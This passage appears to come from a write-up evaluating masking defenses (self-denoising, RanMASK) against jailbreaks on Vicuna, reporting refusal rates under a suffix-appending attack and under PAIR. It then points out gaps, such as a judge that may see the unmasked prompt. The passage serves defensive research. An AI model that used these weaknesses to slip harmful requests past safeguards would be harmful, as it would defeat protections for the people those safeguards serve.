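They tested 50 harmful requests on Vicuna, another language model from 2023, and counted only clear refusals as successes. In one test, the prompts came from a program that appends a string of characters to the request, and they had already fooled the undefended model. With 30% masking, Vicuna refused all 50 requests under self-denoising and 86% of them under RanMASK. Against PAIR, a program that rewrites its prompts in response to the defended system, the refusal rates were 68% with self-denoising, 66% with RanMASK and 28% for Vicuna alone.

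None of these refusals is certified, because the method masks too few words. The judge's printed instructions also include the user's prompt. If that means the unmasked prompt, the attacker's words can reach the judge even when the masks hide all of them. An attacker who writes the whole prompt also doesn't need to stay within a few words of a harmless original.
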